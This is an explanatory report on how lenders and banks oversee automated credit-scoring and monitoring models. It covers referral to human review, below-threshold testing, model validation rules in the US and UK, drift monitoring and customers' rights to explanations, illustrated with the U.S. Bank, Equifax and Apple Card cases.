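Securities firms have a similar problem with software that searches emails for suspicious words. FINRA warned in 2007 that a broker could evade the software by avoiding those words or sending an image, and that it could not read encrypted documents. FINRA advised firms to consider combining keyword searches with random review and to keep the list of words confidential. Loan applicants who learn what triggers a review may adapt too, for instance by asking for £9,900 when the bank reviews every loan above £10,000.

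In money-laundering checks, banks use below-threshold testing to find out what their software misses. Investigators review a sample of transactions that scored just too low to trigger an alert, and if many turn out to be suspicious, the bank should lower its threshold. *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), an enforcement document from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), describes a bank that was fined after ignoring such results.

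U.S. Bank limited the number of alerts that its monitoring system generated, and from 2007 it tested transactions that fell just below those limits. In November 2011 its staff concluded that, over the past year, an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in these tests had led the bank to file a suspicious activity report. The limits were therefore causing the bank to miss many transactions that it had a duty to report, although such a report does not prove a crime. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds for alerts, but that would have required more investigators, and the bank had only about 30 when its assets exceeded $340 billion. The bank kept the limits and stopped the testing in April 2012.

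According to FinCEN, the bank ended the tests because they showed it was failing to deal with a continuing problem. A later review of limited periods found that the bank's suppression of alerts had kept it from reporting over $318 million in suspicious activity. FinCEN set the penalty at $185 million, which also covered other failings.

The tests worked well, although they covered only transactions just below the limits. The problem was that nobody at the bank had to act on the results. An employee had noted that staffing levels alone increasingly determined how many alerts the team investigated. The hypothetical lender could make the same mistake if it treated 4,000 reviews as a fixed total. That number is a reasonable start, but managers should have to increase it, or reduce what the model decides alone, when reviewers keep finding serious errors.

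### Applicants whose repayment nobody sees

Even careful reviewers may share the model's mistakes about the people it refuses. If both the model and the underwriters overestimate the risk of lending to self-employed people, reviewers will confirm the wrong refusals. Repayment records won't reveal the error, because refused applicants have no loans to repay. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) studies this difficulty, which arises whenever a decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. It also affects the next version of a loan model, because developers fit it mostly to applicants whom the old one accepted.

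The most direct remedy is to approve a small random share of the applicants the model would refuse and see whether they repay. Suppose that each month the lender approves the £8,000 loan, on which it breaks even at a default risk of 10%, for 300 randomly chosen applicants with an estimated risk of 12%. If the estimate is right, each loan loses £120 on average, and the experiment costs £36,000 a month.

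After six months, the lender has made 1,800 of these loans at a cost of £216,000, and must wait about another year to see how they perform. If 12% of the borrowers default, the 95% range is about 10.5% to 13.5%, which is just narrow enough to confirm that the cut-off excludes unprofitable loans. If only 8% default, the loans earn an average profit of £120 each, and the lender has been turning away good customers.

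The remedy is much harder to justify for applicants further above the cut-off. Lending to an applicant with a 30% risk of default would cost the lender £1,200 on average, and a borrower who defaults may suffer for years from debt collection and a damaged credit record. The lender should therefore concentrate on applicants just above the cut-off and offer the loan only to those who pass its affordability checks. Smaller loans would limit the harm, but the results would be less informative because people may find £1,000 easier to repay than £8,000. As a result, the lender can learn a good deal about applicants it nearly accepted but almost nothing about those it considers riskiest.

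Cheaper methods give weaker evidence. A credit agency's records may show that some refused applicants borrowed from another lender and repaid, but applicants whom another lender accepted were probably safer than the rest. The bank could also assign the cases in its referral band to underwriters at random. Lenient underwriters will approve some applicants whom strict ones would refuse, and those loans show how such borrowers perform. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method based on such differences in leniency. The method costs nothing extra, but it covers only the cases that underwriters decide.

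When a bank blocks a card payment, it can usually ask the customer whether the payment was hers. It therefore learns about far more of its mistakes in fraud detection than in lending, and it learns about them within hours.

### Letting the model refer uncertain cases

Sampling finds errors among decisions a model has already made, while referral passes some cases to a person instead of letting the model decide them. Researchers call referral the reject option, where "reject" means declining to decide the case, not refusing the applicant. The Financial Stability Board gives a low confidence score as an example of when a person might step in.

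C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives the best rule for such referrals. If a referral has a fixed cost c and a wrong decision costs L, the system should refer a case when the probability of a wrong decision exceeds c / L. At the lender's £5 per review and £500 loss per wrong decision, the system would refer any case with more than a 1% chance of error.

That calculation assumes that the person who receives the case is always right. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) introduced a method called learning to defer, in which the system also takes account of how well the person is likely to do. In a simplified form, it refers a case x only if

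[m(x) − r(x)] · L > c

where m(x) is the model's probability of being wrong about the case and r(x) is the reviewer's. Near the cut-off, the model is wrong 8% of the time. If an underwriter would be wrong 3% of the time, referral saves 5% of £500, or £25, for a £5 review. But if the model is wrong in 20% of unusual cases and the underwriter would be wrong in 25%, the lender should not refer them until she has better information. This is the break-even test for review applied to each case separately.

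Developers need examples of people's decisions on all kinds of cases to estimate r(x), but most banks have them only for the cases they already refer to people. The monthly sample can fill this gap because reviewers judge files from every group without seeing the model's answer.

Review teams also have limited time, and some members are better than others at particular cases. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves et al., 2024) presents a system that takes both into account. In fraud-detection tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with simpler methods. Real analysts get tired, change their habits and disagree, so a bank should expect a smaller reduction until it has tested the system on its own staff.

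Such a test is difficult because the bank doesn't normally know what would have happened to a referred case if the model had decided it. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba and colleagues, 2025) offers a solution. If the bank refers every case with more than a 5% chance of error, it can compare cases at 5.1%, which people decided, with cases at 4.9%, which the model decided. The cases are otherwise nearly identical, so a sudden jump in accuracy at the threshold measures the effect of referral. The result applies only to cases close to the threshold, and does not show whether people also improve decisions on cases with a 20% chance of error.

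Lenders can misuse referral to human review to treat applicants unfairly. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser et al., 2025) shows that a dishonest institution could train a model to appear uncertain about a chosen group while remaining accurate overall. A lender could then leave those applicants waiting for a human decision and blame the model's uncertainty. The paper proposes using a separate set of cases to check whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right, along with a cryptographic proof that the confidence scores come from the model in use.

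Even an honest bank should run the first of these checks, because its model may be overconfident by accident. Suppose the model estimates a chance of error below 1% for a group of decisions, but 4% of a random sample from that group are wrong. Too few cases are then reaching the bank's underwriters. To discover this, the bank needs a random sample of unreferred decisions, because the referred cases provide no evidence about the others.

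## How are the model and its developers supervised?

Banks supervise a model by having people who did not build it challenge the developers' choices, and by comparing its predictions with actual outcomes for as long as it is in use. This can prevent more errors than checking individual decisions, because a single fault in the model can affect many applicants. US and UK supervisors largely agree on what the checks should cover but differ on how firmly to require them. There is little published evidence on how many faults the checks catch.

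### Why one fault causes thousands of errors

Suppose a developer at the hypothetical lender writes code that treats four-weekly pay as monthly pay. People paid every four weeks receive 13 payments a year, but the code counts 12 and understates their income by about 8%. If 5,000 of the 100,000 monthly applicants are paid this way and the error changes the decision for 6% of them, the lender wrongly refuses 300 people a month. Reviewers would have to notice the error separately in each applicant's file, while a colleague who reads the code could fix it for everyone in an afternoon.

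Four people testing the model for two months at £6,000 a month each would cost £48,000. If this is the only fault they find and the lender uses the model for two years, they would prevent 7,200 wrong decisions at less than £7 each, compared with £38 for each error found by the cheapest of the earlier sampling designs.

Many errors have no such common cause. An applicant may mistype her income, or the data may not show that she is about to lose her job, and checking the developers will not prevent those errors. Having so few developers is also dangerous, because one careless change can harm thousands of people overnight.

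"Developer oversight" can mean that developers monitor their own model or that other people supervise the developers. A bank needs both. Developers know where the model is weak and can investigate quickly when something breaks. But they chose the data and the tests, and they may have a launch date to meet, so someone else should check whether their choices were sound.

### Equifax's three weeks of wrong scores

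On 17 March 2022 Equifax, a large US credit reference agency, changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. The server then measured time from a fixed date instead of the current date in some calculations, including the one that checked whether a consumer had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. The scoring formulas had not changed, but they received wrong inputs until 8 April.

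According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025), Equifax's own analysis showed that over 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were too low by 25 points or more. Thousands may have been offered worse credit terms. Equifax also sold some of the wrong inputs to other companies, whose own scores may have been wrong as a result.

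The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into its live system. The agency's case page, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, lists a $15 million penalty, which also covered failures in how Equifax handled disputes about credit records. Equifax neither admitted nor denied the findings.

A lender's case reviewers would have had little chance of noticing the error. Suppose an underwriter opened a file in late March and saw a score of 668 that should have been 680. Nothing on her screen would have shown the higher figure, and 668 is an ordinary score. To find the error, she would have had to recalculate the inputs from the credit record and run them through a formula she did not have. If the record contradicted one of the inputs, she might have reversed the decision on that file, but she would probably have thought it was an isolated mistake.

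Equifax's testers were much better placed to catch the error. Without needing to understand the scoring formula, they could have run a few thousand stored credit files through the old and new code and investigated every score that changed without a good reason. This test could still miss the error if the fixed date was close to the release date, because the scores would hardly differ at first. Testers can deal with that by repeating the test with the system's clock set several months ahead.

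Lenders that receive new scores for their existing customers every month could have run a cruder check by counting how many scores had fallen by 25 points or more. If that number suddenly triples among customers who have nothing else in common, the scoring system is a more likely cause than the customers.

In the same month, another coding error at Equifax duplicated disputed debt-collection entries in 46,400 credit files. Equifax fixed the code on 12 April, which prevented new duplicates, but did not finish removing the existing ones until at least November.

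### The choices developers should record and defend

Code is comparatively easy to check because testers usually know what it should do. Many of the developers' other choices are matters of judgement, so the bank should record the reasons for them and have someone else challenge them. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), or SS1/23, an independent expert should be able to use these records to understand how the model operates and reproduce its results.

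The record begins with the model's purpose. If developers built the model for loans of up to £10,000 to existing customers, nobody should use it for £25,000 loans to new customers without further tests. UK banks must therefore compare each model's intended use with its actual use in their model inventory.

The training data should represent the customers the model will score. Loans from 2020 and 2021 may be a poor guide, for example, because payment holidays during the pandemic hid some borrowers' difficulties. Developers can exclude those years, but they then have fewer loans for training and should explain the choice.

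The **definition of default** determines what the model predicts. In the earlier example, a borrower defaults by missing three monthly payments within the first year, so a four-year loan that fails in its third year counts as a success. Developers could instead count a single missed payment within six months, which would give them more cases sooner. But this would also count people who changed bank accounts and forgot to move a direct debit, so the bank would refuse some applicants because they seemed disorganised.

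Developers also decide which **variables to exclude**. Some are unlawful to use or are proxies for characteristics that are, and others are not yet available when the bank makes its decision. For example, a model trained on records that include debt-collection calls will look very accurate in tests, because mainly borrowers in trouble get such calls, but it will be much less accurate for new applicants, who have not had any. A validator can catch this by checking when the bank obtained each piece of information.

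Developers usually test a model on a random part of their data that they did not use to build it. Out-of-time tests, which use data from a later period, are harder to pass. Developers might fit the model to loans from 2022 and 2023, then test it on loans from 2024. Suppose it predicts that 6% of borrowers will default. If 6.1% default in the random sample but 8.5% default in the 2024 sample, the model depends on conditions that have since changed.

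**Bias tests** compare a model's results across groups. Suppose a model predicts an average default risk of 8% for both the men and the women in a large group of past borrowers, but 5% of the women and 9% of the men defaulted. The model overestimates the women's risk, so the bank would probably refuse some women it should accept. A lender that doesn't record its customers' ethnicity can't run the same test directly for ethnic groups, and should document that gap.

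Validators should also check the figures behind the cut-off. The lender's 10% cut-off assumes a £600 profit on a good loan and a £5,400 loss on a bad one. If a bad loan actually costs £7,000, the break-even risk falls to 7.9%, and the lender loses money on average on the loans it approves with a risk between 7.9% and 10%, even though the model is accurate.

Finally, someone has to **approve changes**. UK banks must test material changes by comparing the model's output before and after each change with actual outcomes. But if the lender skips these tests for any change that affects fewer than 1% of decisions, twelve monthly changes of 0.8% each could together affect almost a tenth of its decisions in a year. In a 2025 presentation to banks, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable*, the Prudential Regulation Authority recommended tracking the combined effect of such changes.

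### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, three US banking agencies issued new guidance on models, replacing a text from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers machine-learning models for scoring loans but not generative AI or AI agents.

The agencies want banks to give more attention to models with higher materiality, such as the hypothetical lender's loan model. If a model that predicts branch queues is immaterial, the bank may only need to list it, monitor it and notice if its use grows. The agencies consider inherent risk separately from materiality. A boosted-tree model can have the same materiality as a scorecard for the same loans but a higher inherent risk, because it is more complex.

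*Effective challenge* is critical analysis of a model by experts who can find its problems, are independent enough to remain objective, and have the standing and influence to get it changed. A skilled statistician whose objections cannot delay a launch does not provide effective challenge.

Model validation has three components under the guidance:

- **Conceptual soundness** covers the model's design, including its assumptions and data. The agencies accept that examining the theory may be impractical for some models, and suggest interpretability measures or comparisons with other models instead. This makes room for opaque models.
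- **Outcomes analysis** compares the model's output with real results, such as predicted and actual defaults.
- **Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

Banks generally validate a model before its first use. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, the agencies advise the bank to consider controls such as limits on use and closer monitoring.

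Yet the agencies state that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its loan model therefore cannot object merely because the bank departed from the guidance. She has to show that the omission was unsafe or unlawful, which is harder before anyone has suffered harm.

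The agencies cite existing regulations for this limit, so the principle is not new. But examiners no longer have some more specific texts, because the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the agency's handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that the 2011 guidance was meant to reduce the risk of using bad models, while the new guidance also accounts for the risk of not using models. This second risk is a fair reason to spare minor models from heavy checks, but a weak reason to make validation optional for a major loan model.

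In June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, citing unnamed sources, that examiners had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas. The sources said the agencies were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management.

### How the UK's approach differs

The Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23 has applied since May 2024. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce risk when a model performs poorly. Much of it resembles the US guidance, but the Authority expects banks to follow SS1/23.

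| | US: SR 26-2 | UK: SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|
| Main scope | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Firms with permission to use their own models to calculate required capital |
| Status | No criticism for non-compliance alone | Supervisory expectations, with self-assessments at least once a year |
| Independence | Enough to remain objective | Separate reporting lines for validators |
| Code | No separate component of validation | Check that code is accurate, controlled and auditable |
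| Monitoring | Bank decides who is responsible | Model owners, users or developers may do it, and validators consider whether it is adequate |

The UK text addresses an error like Equifax's more directly. It requires banks to rigorously control changes to the systems that run models, and to have sound controls over important calculations that do not count as models. The US definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules, so a bank might not apply its model checks to a date calculation that feeds a score.

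But the UK's SS1/23 doesn't cover a lender that uses the regulators' standard formulas to calculate its capital, even if it makes 100,000 automated decisions a month. The regulator only invites such firms to consider the principles. For consumer lending, the number of people affected would be a better test of whether a firm should have to validate its models.

The two countries moved in different directions in the same month. Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* describes an April 2026 amendment that extended the UK principles to stress-testing models. Firms do not seem to find the principles very burdensome. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables supported the regulator's framework, including SS1/23, because it left them room to innovate.

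### Monitoring for drift

A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because its applicants or the economy change. Banks call this drift. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the current spread of scores with the spread when developers built the model:

PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the original share of applicants in score band i, and aᵢ is the current share. Suppose half the applicants originally scored in the lower of two bands and half in the upper, but now 60% score in the lower band and 40% in the upper. The index is

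(0.6 − 0.5) · ln(0.6 / 0.5) + (0.4 − 0.5) · ln(0.4 / 0.5) = 0.018 + 0.022 ≈ 0.04

Lenders often treat an index below 0.1 as stable, investigate between 0.1 and 0.25, and regard anything higher as a major shift. Some set the upper threshold at 0.2 instead. If two bands start out equal, the split has to reach about 66/34 for the index to pass 0.1 and about 74/26 for it to pass 0.25.

These levels are conventions, and the same value can mean different things at different lenders. If the applicants have not really changed, chance alone produces an average index of roughly

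(k − 1) · (1/n + 1/m)

for k bands and samples of n and m applicants. With ten bands and 100 applicants in each sample, that is 0.18, enough to trigger an investigation for no reason. With 100,000 in each, it is about 0.0002. A PSI of 0.04 is therefore well within chance for the small lender but clear evidence of a change for the hypothetical one, although both would call it stable under the usual rule.

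The index also doesn't show whether the model's predictions are right. An advertising campaign might attract younger applicants and raise the index to 0.3 while the model remains accurate. In a recession, applicants might have the same scores as before but default at 9% instead of 6%, and the index would stay at zero.

The index could also easily miss a fault like Equifax's. Suppose a lender has ten equal score bands, and a coding error moves 30% of the applicants in each band into the next band down. Only the top and bottom bands change in size, because the others gain as many people as they lose. The index is just 0.019. Comparing each person's new score with their previous one would reveal the problem immediately.

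Outcomes analysis tests the model's predictions against what borrowers later do. Of 10,000 borrowers with a predicted default risk of 6%, about 600 should default. If defaults were independent, the number would rarely exceed 650 by chance, so 700 would be a sign that the model underestimates risk. In practice, rising unemployment affects many borrowers at once, so the bank should expect wider variation. The full results take a year, but the bank can compare missed first payments with those on earlier loans after a month or two.

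The bank has to check the model often enough for the results to be useful. In its 2025 presentation, the Prudential Regulation Authority warned that six-monthly monitoring may be too infrequent for models that update themselves. It had also found that banks' policies often linked the frequency of monitoring to a model's importance without setting numerical limits. The hypothetical lender makes 600,000 decisions in six months. Equifax's error lasted 22 days, so it could have begun and ended between six-monthly checks. Software can check scores and approval rates every day, while people study repayment results each month or quarter.

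The regulator also warned that a machine-learning model may deteriorate too abruptly for a bank to repair it in time. It suggested that banks set clear numerical triggers for revalidating a model and approve a fallback model in advance.

### Who should do the checking?

The Financial Stability Board's June draft excludes developers from monitoring to promote objectivity. The UK regulator allows developers to monitor their own model. The US agencies say the quality of validation depends on its rigour and effectiveness rather than on how the bank organises its risk function, but they still want the people who challenge a model to be independent enough to stay objective.

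Developers who validate their own model can explain away a bad result, especially if their bonuses depend on the model. But a separate validation department achieves little if its staff need the developers to explain every line of code, and a small bank with three data scientists may not be able to set one up.

The sensible solution is for developers to run the daily checks and investigate faults, while independent staff choose the limits in advance, receive the results directly and decide whether a breach matters. This would satisfy the UK rules and serve most of the purpose of the Board's draft. A small bank could give the independent role to an outside validator or to a data scientist who works on another product. SS1/23 also mentions review of the validators' test results by an independent party.

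Whoever validates the model should not gain from its approval, and needs direct access to people who can stop it. Otherwise managers can ignore the results, as managers at U.S. Bank did with tests of its money-laundering alerts. A validator who reports only to the head of lending could also be ignored if the bank has already announced the launch to investors.

### Do validators catch what developers miss?

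One objection is that validators share the developers' blind spots, because both groups often have the same training, use the same software and see the same data. Suppose a model has 100 faults and its developers find 80. If validators find 80% of the remaining 20, four are left. But if neither group would think to test for ten of those 20, validators find eight of the other ten and leave 12. The second check still helps, but much less than the validators' 80% success rate suggests.

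There is some evidence that developers and validators can share weaknesses. The Prudential Regulation Authority's presentation described research that tested SHAP and similar explanation methods on data in which the true importance of each input was known. When inputs were correlated, the methods often ranked them wrongly. Several placed an input whose true rank was 35th among the top three. A developer and a validator who both relied on such a ranking could make the same mistake.

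The regulator also warned that the usual division of data into training and test sets can miss problems when the whole sample differs from the bank's customers. Tests on clean data can overstate how well a model will perform in use. The regulator had also seen banks list some machine-learning models as low complexity in their inventories, although their policies rated all such models as at least medium. Those models might then receive lighter validation than the banks' own rules require.

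Oliver Wyman (2025) reports similar problems from a discussion with heads of model risk at ten banks and building societies. Early experiments with AI had exposed gaps in their inventories, monitoring and validation. Oliver Wyman is a consultancy and may profit from helping firms fix such gaps, but its account agrees with the regulator's.

These observations of poor practice do not show what share of faults validation catches. The Financial Stability Board gives a more encouraging example, in which a bank postponed a machine-learning model for trading after tests gave disappointing results and revealed that the training data did not represent the data the model would process in use. The case shows that testing can stop a weak model, but because the tests took place during development, it does not show that independent validators find what developers have missed.

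A bank can estimate how many faults its validators miss by planting faults in a copy of a model. If validators find six of ten planted faults and nine real ones, they have probably found about 60% of the real faults, which would leave six undiscovered. The estimate is too optimistic if the planted faults are easier to find than the real ones, so someone outside the validation team should design them, ideally basing them on past incidents such as Equifax's.

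People from different backgrounds also make blind spots easier to avoid. An underwriter may know that nurses' overtime varies from month to month, and a complaints handler may have heard from twenty customers paid every four weeks. The Financial Stability Board recommends asking staff to try to make a model fail, and comparing it with one that uses different data or methods. The monthly random sample of decisions also helps, because a reviewer who checks a payslip can find a wrong income figure even if no developer or validator thought to test for it.

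## What is owed to a customer whose decision nobody reviewed?

When nobody has reviewed a decision, the bank owes the customer an accurate reason that she can check, a review by someone able to change the result, and a correction if the decision was wrong. A low average error rate doesn't replace these protections, because it doesn't help the customers whose cases the model got wrong. The law gives customers only some of them. US lenders must give reasons for a refusal but don't have to reconsider it, while customers in the EU and the UK can also ask for a human review if the decision was solely automated.

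Under the mostly high-risk sampling design, the hypothetical lender reviews 500 of its 90,000 routine files a month. If the model wrongly refuses a routine applicant, a reviewer has a 1 in 180 chance of drawing her file. She may be able to spot and point out wrong information about herself at once, but only if she knows what the bank relied on.

### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

Congress required lenders to explain refusals in the hope that this would discourage discrimination and teach applicants how to improve their credit, according to a passage quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell a consumer its decision (CFPB, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*). If the lender refuses, it must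 state its specific principal reasons or tell her how to obtain them. Saying only that she failed its internal standards or scored too low is not enough.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons a lender gives to match the factors it actually scored, even if the applicant would not see how they relate to credit. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she has lived at her address for too short a time.

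The commentary also allows lenders to choose the reasons in more than one way. Suppose an applicant scores 500 on the points-based scorecard, where the pass mark is 520, because she gets no points for payment history after missing a payment and none for time in the same job after recently changing jobs. Applicants who only just pass average 20 points for payment history and 25 for time in the same job, while all applicants average 30 and 12. She falls furthest short on time in the same job when compared with those who only just passed, but on payment history when compared with all applicants. The lender may use either comparison, and on a scorecard with twenty factors, that choice could determine which ones appear in the notice.

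A boosted-tree model does not assign fixed points that a lender can compare, so the lender would need an explanation method such as SHAP, whose results also depend on the comparison group. The commentary allows other methods if they produce substantially similar results, but it does not explain how to test for similarity when a model has no points.

The CFPB once gave more specific guidance. In a 2022 circular, it told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving reasons. In a second circular, released in 2023 and later published in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2024), it warned them not to tick the closest reason on a sample form if that reason was inaccurate. For example, if an algorithm rejected an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

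The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as saying that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that the agency should not enforce or rely on the guidance. The withdrawal did not repeal the regulation, so a lender with an opaque model must still give specific and accurate reasons, although it can no longer look to the circulars for the agency's current view of what that means.

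Regulation B changed in July 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes. None concerns refusal notices, but one removed the provisions that supported liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. An applicant who learns from a notice that such a practice counted against her can therefore do less with that information than before.

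### What explanation does EU law require?

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

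In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by not giving CK meaningful information about the logic of the decision, or at least adequate reasons for withholding it. The agency disclosed nothing more, and the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the judgment decided that the agency had done enough. CK went back to court, and the Austrian judges asked the Court of Justice what the agency owed her.

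In February 2025 (case C-203/22) the EU Court of Justice held that a person subject to a solely automated decision has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used and how. The company must explain even complex calculations, and sending a complicated formula or describing every step is not enough. The Court suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

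The agency had also relied on trade secrecy. Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Sending disputes to an authority or court is a sensible compromise, because a bank can protect its model from competitors but can't decide alone what is secret.

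A bank with a boosted-tree model could probably comply by giving accurate counterfactual explanations. But a customer can rarely tell whether an explanation is true, which is the harder problem. CK noticed a discrepancy only because the refusal did not fit her supposedly good credit standing, and the Court ruled more than five years after she first won in court. A bank should therefore check a sample of its explanations for accuracy, along with the decisions themselves.

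Article 86 of the AI Act can cover decisions in which a person was genuinely involved, which the ruling does not. It applies to decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk systems, including credit models. If an underwriter decides a referred application after seeing the model's score, the applicant can ask the bank to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, provided the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

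Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide this right. The new Consumer Credit Directive largely provides it for ordinary consumer loans, since its right to human intervention includes an explanation. Article 86 may therefore matter more for mortgages, which the directive does not cover. Because the article depends on the postponed rules for high-risk systems, borrowers may not be able to rely on it before December 2027.

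### Useful and useless reasons

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant because its records show that she owes £9,000. That total includes a £4,000 loan that she has repaid but the credit reference agency still lists. The lender could word the reason in several ways.

| Reason given | What she can do with it |
|---|---|
| "You did not meet our lending criteria." | Nothing |
| "Level of debt." | Guess that the bank thinks she owes too much |
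| "Debt added 9 percentage points to your estimated risk." | Learn that debt mattered, but not whether the figure was right |
| "Our records show debts of £9,000, including a £4,000 loan from Northern Bank. We would have approved your application with debts of £7,000." | See that the loan is listed in error and send proof that she repaid it |

Regulation B rules out the first reason but would probably allow the second. Only the last gives her a fact to check. To provide it, the lender has to keep the exact inputs behind each decision and rerun the model with a different debt figure, both of which software can do automatically.

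One objection to giving detailed reasons is that they teach people to cheat. An applicant who knows that £7,000 of debt would have been acceptable may hide £2,000 next time. Banks should address this by verifying debts independently, rather than by withholding reasons that honest applicants need to correct mistakes. The objection is stronger in fraud detection, because a criminal who learns why a bank blocked one payment can disguise the next.

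Sometimes a bank is not allowed to give a customer its reasons. If it has reported her for suspected money laundering, the law generally forbids it to tell her. She cannot correct a mistake she doesn't know about, so the bank should have a person examine the evidence before it closes her account.

### How a review on request should work

The GDPR leaves the procedure for a human review largely to the bank. For a refused loan, the hypothetical lender could proceed as follows:

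1. It tells the applicant in the refusal notice that the decision was automated, gives the reasons, and includes a link and a phone number for requesting a free review.
2. She explains what she thinks is wrong and sends any evidence, such as a letter confirming that she repaid the loan.
3. A reviewer reads her explanation before looking at the model's score, checks the disputed facts and calls her if anything is unclear.
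4. The reviewer corrects any wrong data and has the model recalculate the score. If the model still refuses the loan, she considers facts that it cannot take into account, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.
5. She approves the loan or explains why the applicant's evidence did not change the result, and tells her where she can complain next.
6. If the bank was wrong, it offers the loan on the original terms, asks the credit agency to correct its records and looks for other customers affected by the same fault.

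The reviewer needs new information, enough time to check it and the authority to approve the loan herself. If any of these is missing, the review can easily just repeat the model's answer. Until it is updated, a loan model always calculates the same score from the same inputs, so a reviewer who only reruns the application will refuse it again. A reviewer who believes the applicant but has no authority to approve anyone above the cut-off will also refuse it. The lender can detect such reviews by recording whether the reviewer obtained any new information, how long she spent on the case and which of the applicant's points she answered.

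Few lenders publish how many customers request reviews or how often staff reverse the decision. The hypothetical lender can still estimate whether reviews are worthwhile. Suppose it refuses 30,000 applicants a month, 900 of them wrongly. If 20% of the wrongly refused applicants and 2% of the others request a review, it will receive 180 justified requests and 582 unjustified ones.

Almost a quarter of the refusals that applicants ask to have reviewed contain an error, compared with 3% of all refusals. If all errors count equally, reviewing every refusal would reduce errors only if reviewers were at least 32 times as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a right one. For the requested reviews, they would need to be only about 3 times as likely. The applicants' evidence should also help reviewers distinguish wrong refusals from right ones. At half an hour a file, the lender would need about three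 reviewers.

Even if those three never made a mistake, 720 wrongly refused applicants would get no help because they did not ask. The lender therefore still needs its monthly sample and its tests of the model.

### The Apple Card complaints

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card, in August 2019. That November, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher, Banking Dive reported. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a tenfold difference in his household and wrote that it was "hard to get to a human for a correction", as quoted by PaymentsJournal.

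New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman, analysing data on about 400,000 applicants from the state. In March 2021 it reported no unlawful discrimination and said that men and women with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes. According to Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021), Goldman identified the factors behind its decisions, such as income, debt and missed payments, and these appeared consistent with its credit policy. The department's head also described a common misunderstanding among people who are only authorised users of a spouse's accounts, who may wrongly believe that they and their spouse share a credit profile.

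The department was more critical of how Goldman treated applicants. American Banker's *Goldman didn’t discriminate with Apple Card, N.Y. regulator says* reported that the department found "deficiencies in customer service" and said a perceived lack of transparency had undermined trust. Approved customers had to wait six months before they could appeal their credit terms, a policy the companies changed after the investigation began. The department thought better management of the launch might have prevented these problems, according to MacRumors' *Investigation Clears Goldman Sachs of Apple Card Gender Bias* (2021).

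Goldman also re-examined the files of some women with much lower limits than their husbands and raised their limits to match, according to DP Tribune's *New York’s Department of Financial Services says Apple Card program didn’t violate*, a reposted news story. The increases show that individual customers can still have a case for a different result when a model passes a statistical test for discrimination. They don't prove that the original limits were wrong, because Goldman was under public pressure.

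The investigation did not support Hansson's claim that the outcome was discriminatory, but the complaints exposed a failure to explain decisions and hear appeals. A bank should therefore not dismiss a complaint just because the customer is wrong about what caused the problem.

### Complaints as evidence

Complaints can reveal rare faults that a sample is likely to miss. Each month the model misreads the foreign-currency income of ten applicants, and the mostly high-risk sample has only about a 5% chance of including any of them. If the model wrongly refuses all ten and each has a 20% chance of complaining, the lender has an 89% chance of receiving at least one complaint (1 − 0.8¹⁰) and a 62% chance of receiving two or more. Two similar complaints should prompt staff to look for a common cause, if someone reads them together.

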